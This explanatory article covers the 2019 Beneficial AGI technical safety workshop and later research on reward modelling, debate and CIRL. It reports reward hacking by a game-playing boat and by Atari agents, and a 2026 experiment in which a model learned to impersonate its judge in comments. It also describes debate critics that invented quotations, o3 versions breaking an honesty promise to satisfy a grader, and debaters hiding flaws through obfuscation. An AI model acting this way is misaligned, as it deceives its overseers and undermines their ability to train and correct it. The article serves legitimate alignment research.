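# The technical AGI safety workshop at the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AGI 2019 meeting

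## What was the workshop, who spoke, and what can still be read or watched?

The technical AGI safety workshop was a two-day meeting of AI researchers that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico on 3 and 4 January 2019. FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. A bigger conference followed directly, from the evening of 4 January to 7 January, and the two together were called Beneficial AGI 2019. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. On FLI's event page, *Beneficial AGI 2019*, Gronlund (2019) describes the aim as looking past the safety of present and near-future systems to AGI itself, and exploring how to design it to help create a good future.

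FLI had held two such meetings before. The first, The Future of AI, ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico (Future of Life Institute, *BAI Videos*). The second, at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, had the same format as the 2019 meeting, with a two-day workshop followed by a conference of two and a half days. The 2017 workshop was for researchers with FLI grants, who reported on their projects, and the conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). FLI's page for the 2019 meeting lists no comparable document, but that year's conference closed with an electronic vote to rank action items. Two of the 2019 workshop speakers, Jan Leike and Eric Drexler, had been on a panel together in 2017 about what could go wrong with AGI.

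The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) has short biographies of about 135 people, mostly AI researchers and people who work on AI policy, with some philosophers, investors, lawyers and one film actor. It does not distinguish people who came for the workshop from those who came only for the conference. The technical speakers came from DeepMind (a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company), OpenAI in San Francisco, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Mila (a deep learning institute in Montreal).

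### Alignment and the choice of a reward

Most of the technical talks were about alignment, which means making an AI system act as its users or designers intend. They usually considered systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. The system tries actions, a program gives the results a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whoever writes the scoring program has to make sure that good results, and only good results, get high scores.

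Leike (2019) illustrated this in *Scalable agent alignment* with two pictures side by side. One shows move 37 from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that human commentators had not expected. The other shows a boat in a racing video game that learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Both behaviours were surprising, but AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its builders wanted, while the boat was rewarded for points, a stand-in for winning that it could collect without winning the race.

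An engineer could fix the boat's behavior by rewarding its finishing position. Tasks for which nobody can write such a rule are harder. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) says this is partly because the user understands the objective only implicitly. This leads to what the paper calls the agent alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. In his slides, Leike restricts the talk to one agent and one user. He sets aside three questions that he calls important: whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine and trade off the preferences of different users, and when an agent should disobey.

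### The technical programme

The workshop's session on technical safety ran only from 16:00 to 19:00 on 3 January, although Gronlund calls the workshop technical. The other sessions were mainly about what kind of future the participants wanted, scenarios of how AGI might arrive, and action items. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of FLI, chaired the technical session and gave one of its seven talks, each scheduled for 15 minutes. Four talks were listed under human-in-the-loop approaches, in which people guide a system as it learns or works, and three under theory. The session ended with a half-hour debate.

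| Speaker | Affiliation in January 2019 | Subject | Date | Posted by FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Learning a reward from human judgements, with AI help on hard tasks | 3 Jan | Slides |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI | Iterated amplification and debate, two ways for AI to help people judge AI | 3 Jan | Slides |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which human and robot share a goal that only the human knows | 3 Jan | Nothing |
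| Eric Drexler | FHI | Comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence as many task-bound services | 3 Jan | Slides |
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3 Jan | Slides |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Measuring side effects, disruptions that a task does not require | 3 Jan | Slides |
| Ramana Kumar | DeepMind | Verification, security and containment | 3 Jan | Slides |
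| Stuart Russell | CHAI | Provably beneficial AI | 5 Jan | Slides, video |
| David Krueger | Mila | Summary of the technical workshop | 5 Jan | Slides, video |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Challenges towards AGI | 6 Jan | Slides, video |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI | Overview of AGI safety research | 6 Jan | Slides, video |

The field was young. Hadfield-Menell and Shah were fifth-year doctoral students, and Askell, who worked on AI policy, had recently finished a doctorate in philosophy. Her slides, the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* (2019), start from the problem that people can't give a reliable training signal once a system's behaviour is too complex for them to judge.

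Discussions took up much of the remaining technical time.

| Date | Question | Speakers | Moderator | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Jan | Will future AGI systems be optimising a single long-term goal? | Rohin Shah, Peter Eckersley, Anna Salamon | David Krueger | No |
| 4 Jan | What might the unknown problems in AI safety look like, and how can research agendas capture them? | Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Richard Mallah | Andrew Critch | No |
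| 6 Jan | What are the possible paths to AGI? | Yoshua Bengio, Irina Higgins, Nick Bostrom, Yi Zeng | Joshua Tenenbaum | Yes |
| 6 Jan | What are the key research priorities in AGI safety? | Scott Garrabrant, Daniel Ziegler, Anca Dragan, Eric Drexler | Ramana Kumar | Yes |
| 6 Jan | Do near-term and long-term safety efforts help or hinder each other? | Neil Rabinowitz, Catherine Olsson, Nate Soares, Owain Evans | Jelena Luketina | Yes |
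| 7 Jan | What do the next generation of researchers think the action items should be? | Jaime Fisac, William Saunders, Smitha Milli, El Mahdi El Mhamdi | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Yes |

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and Mila's scientific director, gave the talk that introduced the panel on paths to AGI. In a separate lecture at Peking University in October 2019, *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning* (Bengio, 2019), he said that AI was far from human level. Learning took too many examples, and reinforcement learning took even more, which is a serious problem when a wrong action can kill someone. He also said that there was no good simulator of the world, especially of the people in it. Human designers and labellers still supplied the high-level concepts, and the errors of trained systems showed how shallow their understanding was. By June 2024, in *Catastrophic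 AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (Bengio, 2024), he was emphasising evidence of progress towards human-level AI, including benchmarks on which models could surpass people, and asking what the consequences would be.

A year before the panel met, the Future of Life Institute (2018) had published its own view of near-term and long-term work. It found little trade-off between them in funding or talent, since the two kinds of problem often attract different people, and thought both would gain from a research culture that cares about social impact. It did see some competition for media attention, which could in theory be resolved by giving almost all the airtime to current concerns. The panel included people who worked on each kind of problem. Olsson worked on the robustness of machine learning at Google Brain, and Soares ran MIRI, which studied superintelligence.

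### What FLI published

FLI ran the meeting under a "FrieNDA", its friendly version of a non-disclosure agreement, and posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. There are no videos of the workshop. A month later, Revathi Kumar of FLI (not the speaker Ramana Kumar) promised more videos and slides as speakers approved them, in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019). The missing slides for Hadfield-Menell's talk may therefore mean that he declined, or only that nobody completed the approval process.

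*Technical Workshop Summary* (Krueger, 2019) is the best substitute for the missing recordings. It contains the slides from Krueger's talk summarising the workshop for the conference. The slides cover all seven talks, including Hadfield-Menell's, and record the 3 January debate as one prompt and three bullet points. Krueger was well placed to report on the workshop but was not a detached observer. He had interned at DeepMind in 2018, co-written the reward modelling paper with Leike, and moderated the debate.

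Slides also leave out much of a talk. Three of Leike's have no text beyond the heading "Challenges". FLI's podcasts fill some of the gaps. Their host, Lucas Perry, recorded an episode on CIRL with Hadfield-Menell at the Puerto Rico conference, which Kumar dates to 2018, evidently meaning 2019. FLI also interviewed Leike about recursive reward modelling, his method for tasks that are hard to evaluate, and about his reasons for both hope and pessimism. These interviews show what the two men thought around that time, but they aren't evidence of what either said at the workshop.

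The conference panels are better preserved, since FLI posted videos of all four technical ones. Written accounts of them are thin. The description of the video on paths to AGI, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Possible Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, names the speakers but doesn't include their views. CSER (2019), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, confirms the format and lists the centre's own participants, but most of its wording comes from FLI and it adds little on the content.

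### Shah's map of the field

Shah, who also wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, gave the conference a half-hour overview of work on AGI safety. Shah's *AGI Safety Research Agendas* sorts this work into five avenues: understanding AGI, limited AGI, robustness, helpful AGI and interpretability.

Work on understanding AGI concerns what such a system would be like, and Shah places embedded agency and CAIS there. Limited AGI means a system that can do little damage, either because its builders contain it ("AI boxing") or because they design it to avoid bad behaviour, for instance by penalising side effects. Robustness means that a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions. Work on it includes formal verification (machine-checked proof that a model of a system meets a written specification), red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and the study of inputs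 that fool a trained model. Interpretability, which Shah's slides list as a heading but don't explain, is the attempt to see how a trained system reaches its outputs.

Helpful AGI is the largest part of the map and has four branches. The first, ambitious value learning, would infer human values well enough to load them safely into a superintelligent system. Because of human bias, people do not always act on their values, so inferring values from behaviour requires added assumptions or other evidence, such as facial expressions of regret. In the second, more modest branch, which includes reward modelling, people select the behaviour they want by demonstrating it, comparing examples or giving ratings. In the third, CIRL, the system optimises for the human's goals while it is still learning them. The fourth aims at corrigibility, roughly a system's disposition to help people and to let them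 correct it or switch it off. Shah puts iterated amplification and debate here, along with factored cognition, which splits a question into a tree of smaller ones.

This last branch rests on a different way of dividing up the job. Builders can ask what behaviour they want and then how to get it, using value learning for the definition and reinforcement learning for the optimisation. Or they can ask whether the AI is trying to help and then whether it is good at helping. Shah's closing slide presents these as two routes to helpful AGI, either learning preferences, which leads to corrigibility, or learning corrigibility, which leads to preference learning.

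The slides do not explain the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. A system that has learned what people want should have learned that they want to be able to correct it, and a system that is trying to help should try to find out what people want. Both steps can fail. A system that has learned the preferences slightly wrong and is sure of them has a reason to resist the correction it needs. The second step depends entirely on instilling the motive to help, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence that training has done so.

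Shah also contrasts preventing catastrophe with making outcomes good. He argues in his slides that most behaviours are not catastrophic and most are not good, so good outcomes need a lot of information about humans, while avoiding catastrophe may not. This is the argument for limited AGI as a goal in its own right. The "may" seems important, though. The harmlessness of most possible behaviours would be reassuring if a system picked among them at random, but an optimiser doesn't. For example, circling for points was surely rare among the things a boat could do, and training still arrived at it.

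The workshop's talks did not cover all of this map. Three of the seven (Leike, Askell and Hadfield-Menell) fall under helpful AGI and two (Drexler and Garrabrant) under understanding AGI. Krakovna's falls under limited AGI, and Kumar's under both limited AGI and robustness. Nobody gave a talk on interpretability, although Rabinowitz led a DeepMind group that studied how trained systems solve their problems. Two podcast episodes give a longer version of the survey. The second, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, covers the separate approaches in more depth.

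### Ngo's six arguments

Shah's map shows what people were working on. Richard Ngo, a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team, came away from the meeting struck by how much they differed about why. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, which he wrote soon afterwards, he counts at least six serious arguments, any one of which a person could believe without believing the others:

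1. Maximisers are dangerous. Nobody can write down human values exactly, and a superintelligent system that optimised hard for anything else would take control before people could correct it.
2. The target loading problem. Even with exactly the right goal in hand, nobody knows how to build an agent that actually pursues it.
3. The prosaic alignment problem. AGI built without new insights into intelligence would come to dominate the economy, and competition would punish anyone who slowed down to align it.
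4. The human safety problem. No person would reliably use absolute power well over the long term, so an AI that carries out even a kind person's values is not enough.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities. An AGI that does just what people intend could still help them to invent weapons, entrench a dictatorship or attack infrastructure.
6. Large impacts. AGI will probably change the world a great deal, so it is worth finding out how to direct the change.

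Ngo says these are his own interpretations, which he does not necessarily endorse, and calls the categories subjective. He does not give figures for how many participants held each view. Most of the arguments, he writes, come from the one about maximisers or build on it, and critics had since disputed parts of that argument. Drexler and Shah, for example, questioned whether expected utility maximisation is the right way to think about AGI.

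He argues that more arguments usually make a claim more likely, but weak arguments are easy to invent. When a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, he sees a warning sign of motivated cognition, or reasoning towards an answer one already wants. He calls this weak evidence and counters it with an analogy he credits to Beth Barnes, another participant. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. Their reasons would have varied as much, but the overall concern would still have been sound.

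The comparison answers part of the worry by showing that varied reasons are normal for a technology that does not exist yet. It does not address cases in which people drop a reason under criticism but keep the conclusion, and one meeting in January 2019 cannot show how often that had happened. The variety also creates a practical problem, whatever people's motives, because the arguments call for different work. If Leike's programme succeeded completely for one agent and one user, it would solve much of the target loading problem but would not address misuse or the human safety problem.

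Ngo concluded that the AI safety community was still confused about the problem it faced. He asked for more public writing on the basic ideas, more descriptions of how AGI might be deployed and what could then go wrong, and research agendas that state which problem they address and what they assume. He later wrote a report of this kind, and Filan (2022) interviewed him about it in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*.

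## How can people train AI on tasks they cannot judge?

Askell's slides plot two curves against the strength of an AI system, one for the value people would put on its behaviour and one for the behaviour's actual value. The worry is that the curves diverge once the system passes human level. People can judge a robot's backflip even if they could never program one, but they may not be able to tell whether a proof thousands of pages long contains a mistake. If they reward proofs that look right, training will favour such proofs even when they are wrong.

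Leike's and Askell's slides together cover three methods for such tasks: recursive reward modelling, iterated amplification and debate. All three break a judgement that is too big for a person into pieces that a person can check, and use AI systems to help with the rest. Askell's example is the security of a large computer network. No one person can manage every detail, but the job can be split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways these might interact. These parts can be split further, eventually into questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

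### Reward modelling and its recursive version

Leike's proposal, which he limits to one agent and one user, rests on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough without anyone formally specifying them. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning systems can learn other fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, if they have enough labelled examples.

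The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper acknowledges that this is false for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can be as hard as finding it. It suggests that the user also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. This helps only if the user can follow the explanation, and for the hardest tasks they may not be able to.

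Given both assumptions, a user can train an agent through reward modelling. The agent acts, and the user gives feedback on some of the results, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict this feedback. It then scores everything the agent does, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to get higher scores. The user doesn't have to comment on every action or know how to do the task.

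Reward modeling is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward, as the racing boat did. Leike and colleagues cite an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can correct loopholes as the agent finds them, but Leike and colleagues still call reward hacking "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

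Ordinary reward modelling also stops working when the user can't evaluate the results, and the recursive step is meant to fix this. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, which helps evaluate A₃, and so on. A helper might provide a summary, background information or the solution to a sub-problem. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps evaluate.

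Leike's slide illustrates this with a research paper that the user cannot assess as a whole. Separate assistants can check whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, whether the experiments are correct and whether the proofs are correct. In the final version of the slide, three checks come back positive, one does not apply (as would happen with the proofs in a purely experimental paper), and the user approves.

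The list of checks has to be complete, because training may push the agent in any direction on an aspect that nobody evaluates. A paper could pass all four checks and still address an unimportant question. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions.

### Iterated amplification

Amplification begins with a person and an agent that is not yet very good. The person splits a question into sub-questions, copies of the agent answer them, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The agent then trains on that result, so that it learns to answer directly a question that previously took a person and several copies of itself. In the next round, the person can take on a harder question with copies of the improved agent.

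Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification. The main difference from Askell's version of amplification is that the person provides judgements for the agent to satisfy rather than answers for it to imitate.

Both methods could spread errors. Suppose an answer depends on 100 sub-answers, each of which is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%, and an agent trained on the result will carry any mistakes into the next round. Leike and colleagues list this as an important open question. They suggest using several agents whose mistakes might cancel out, or training agents to find mistakes. If such measures limited the errors enough, one could argue by induction that every agent in the series is aligned, because the first is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another. The paper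 makes this argument conditionally and does not prove the step from one agent to the next.

### Debate

In debate, the helper has an opponent, and whatever one gains the other loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

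In the paper's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each agent makes the most damaging point it can find, the result of a short debate between strong agents is evidence about the whole enormous tree of possible arguments, even though the judge sees only one path through it.

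Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it without language, on a standard set of images of handwritten digits. First they trained an image classifier to act as the judge. It could name a digit from six random pixels with 59.4% accuracy. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge chose between the two digits, picking the one it considered more likely. The liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked, but the honest player still won 88.9% of the time.

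| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debaters were a search program with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates perfect play. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them, so they had no way to fake evidence, which is usually possible in real arguments.

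#### How far could a limited judge reach?

The paper's theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which classes problems by the computing resources they need. Suppose a judge H must answer a question q using only a reasonable amount of computation (formally, an amount polynomial in the size of q). Working alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P, which are quick to solve. If one agent proposes an answer x, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H accepts (q, x)". This is the class NP, where solutions are quick to check but may be very hard to find. If an opponent then replies y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y)", which defines a still harder class. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer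 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and Bob picks again. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

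Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. Using debate in practice also requires a training method that finds the best strategies. The paper leaves it to experiments to test whether its central claim holds for people.

### Hidden flaws

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half is wrong, but a real debater might know that an argument contains a mistake and be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to check. The honest opponent loses because they can't point to the false one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it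 arose without prompting in earlier experiments that Beth Barnes wrote about in 2020.

One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the complete argument in a form a human could check. That gives up much of the benefit of debate, since a programmer would have to document every piece of the code in advance instead of answering one specific criticism.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the roles instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then claim that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims, and she can't show that any one of them is unreasonable. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice, without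 using much more computation than she does.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. The 100-step argument above is unstable because raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that they are all correct from about 37% to about 90%. The authors think it is right to distrust such arguments when the steps rest on fuzzy human judgements, and they describe the protocol as erring on the side of safety.

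The first version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the theorem by using the probability of each subclaim by itself.

### Judges who believe falsehoods

A judge may also not believe a debater who points out a flaw. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no way to win. The researchers suggested training judges, using majority votes, giving more weight to better judges and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

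Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The statements covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

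Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that used weighted voting did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports two of the 2018 suggestions. Debate's 57.6% is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give, so it would make a noisy training signal. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was not statistically significant.

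Debates did not consistently help AI judges. Among judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. This matters because people don't have time to judge every debate in a training run, so developers will want AI judges for most of them.

### Debates between language models

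In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A proposer gave a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Debate beat a version without the critic in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

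It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Results improved mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. The authors acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. The pairings that benefited were also the more capable ones.

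Debate is supposed to work by training the debaters to win, and reward hacking would appear during that training, but none of these experiments included it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did include it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so they could measure when the model was fooling it.

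Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as in the Atari example. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver failed to win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the two-point gain, because on tasks with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

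However, the central claim did not hold without limits on the critic. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by swaying the judge with very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, which a rebuttal by the solver partly offset. The word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain. Mathematics is a favourable test as well, because a judge can check the steps.

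Even reliable debate training would not be enough to show that a system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) work out what else is needed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe to use. Theirs relies on debate to provide a trustworthy reward, and also assumes that training converges, that the system explores enough strategies and that obfuscated arguments can be avoided. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and treat the sketch mainly as a guide to further research.

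### Leike's two assumptions in 2026

Leike's first assumption is that a system can learn what the user wants. In reward modelling, the agent learns about the user's wishes only through a score, so it could learn to pursue the score itself. Whenever the score was right during training, this agent would behave exactly like one that pursued what the user wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewards some feature of the output and a company leadership that wants the opposite.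 For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. They measured reward-seeking by how much more often the feature appears in the first copy's output than in the second's. A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader rewards over what the leadership wants.

In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could only complete its task by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion and the leadership preferred honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preference between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become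 more suggestible.

The results come from coding tasks and from models without the safety training a released product would have, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice. But they suggest that good behaviour under a good grader is only weak evidence that a model has learned its users' intentions. Recursive reward modelling adds helpers to improve the grader, which would make the score more accurate, but the agent would still aim only for a high score.

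The second assumption, that judging is easier than doing, looks doubtful for one kind of work that Leike used as an example. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and on which the researchers felt confident.

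The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on a separate set of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

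Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Leike and colleagues had cited peer review to support their assumption, but peer reviewers see finished experiments, whereas these researchers had to predict which experiments would be worth doing.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found a similar weakness when models judged their own ideas. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing, and ranked them. Another AI system tried to run them all, and three model auditors rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. The experiments the proposers ranked first matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment each model had written down. For work of this kind, models currently seem to find it easier to produce good ideas than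 to recognise them. An assistant with that weakness would struggle to meet the condition that Elasky and colleagues found for debate, that the critic must be a better judge than the person or model it is helping.

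## How can an AI serve preferences it does not know?

The experiments on o3 suggest that an agent trained to earn a score can learn to pursue the score itself. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who leads CHAI, instead treats a reward signal as a human action that carries information about what the human wants. He presents this idea in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from the 2017 Asilomar meeting. A machine built on it would have no reason to tamper with the signal, since a faked score contains no information about human preferences.

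Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for his talk at the 2019 conference, puts the idea in three principles, in which "robot" can mean any AI system:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The robot starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its source of information about them.

In most AI research, the designer specifies an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell uses image classification as one example of how this can go wrong. Designers typically train a classifier as if all mistakes were equally bad, and then face a public relations disaster when it labels a person as a gorilla. A classifier that was uncertain about how bad its mistakes are could classify the safe cases, return "don't know" for the others and request more feedback from people.

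### A game with one shared goal

Hadfield-Menell's workshop talk was about CIRL, the mathematical version of these principles. Krueger's summary slides say that reinforcement learning defines rationality for an AI system alone, while CIRL defines it for a human and an AI system together.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with using it to align a robot. A robot that adopts the preferences of someone who wants coffee may end up wanting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the human does the task as efficiently as possible, but an efficient demonstration is often a bad way to teach. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where to find the spare supplies.

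In a CIRL game, a human and a robot act in the same world. The game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions. The reward depends on the state, both actions and θ, which stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. Both players receive the same reward, and the best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

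Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play its part in an optimal pair by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games in which both players have private information, although it can still be very hard.

The model assumes that the human's preferences never change and that both players can see the whole state of the world. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), an interview recorded at the meeting, Hadfield-Menell readily agreed that these assumptions are unrealistic. He wanted a simpler, related problem on which researchers could make progress. He also used CIRL to compare other proposals, such as debate, which pairs a human strategy for judging arguments with an AI strategy for making them.

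### Paperclips and staples

Russell's slides illustrate CIRL with a small game from the 2016 paper. The human values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ. θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more, but the robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1 and considers every value equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

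Without the robot, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = $1.02, compared with $1.00 for one of each. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that the human prefers staples and would make 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50 × (0.49 + 0.51) = $50.00, for a total of $51.00. The human therefore does better by making one of each, which is worth two cents less at first but keeps the robot from drawing too strong a conclusion.

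The slide's numbers also determine the range of θ for which making one of each is worthwhile. Making one of each leads to a total value of 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each is at least as good as two staples when 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446. The same argument for two paperclips gives 92θ ≤ 51, so θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.554.

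When the robot sees the human make one of each, its average estimate of θ is 0.5, so its best reply is to make 50 of each. That earns $50 on average, while 90 of one kind would earn only $45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same range. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Averaged over every possible value of θ, this deliberate teaching adds only about 27 cents to a total of $69. Most of the benefit comes from the robot simply watching the human, because otherwise it would make 50 of each every time and the average total would be $51.50.

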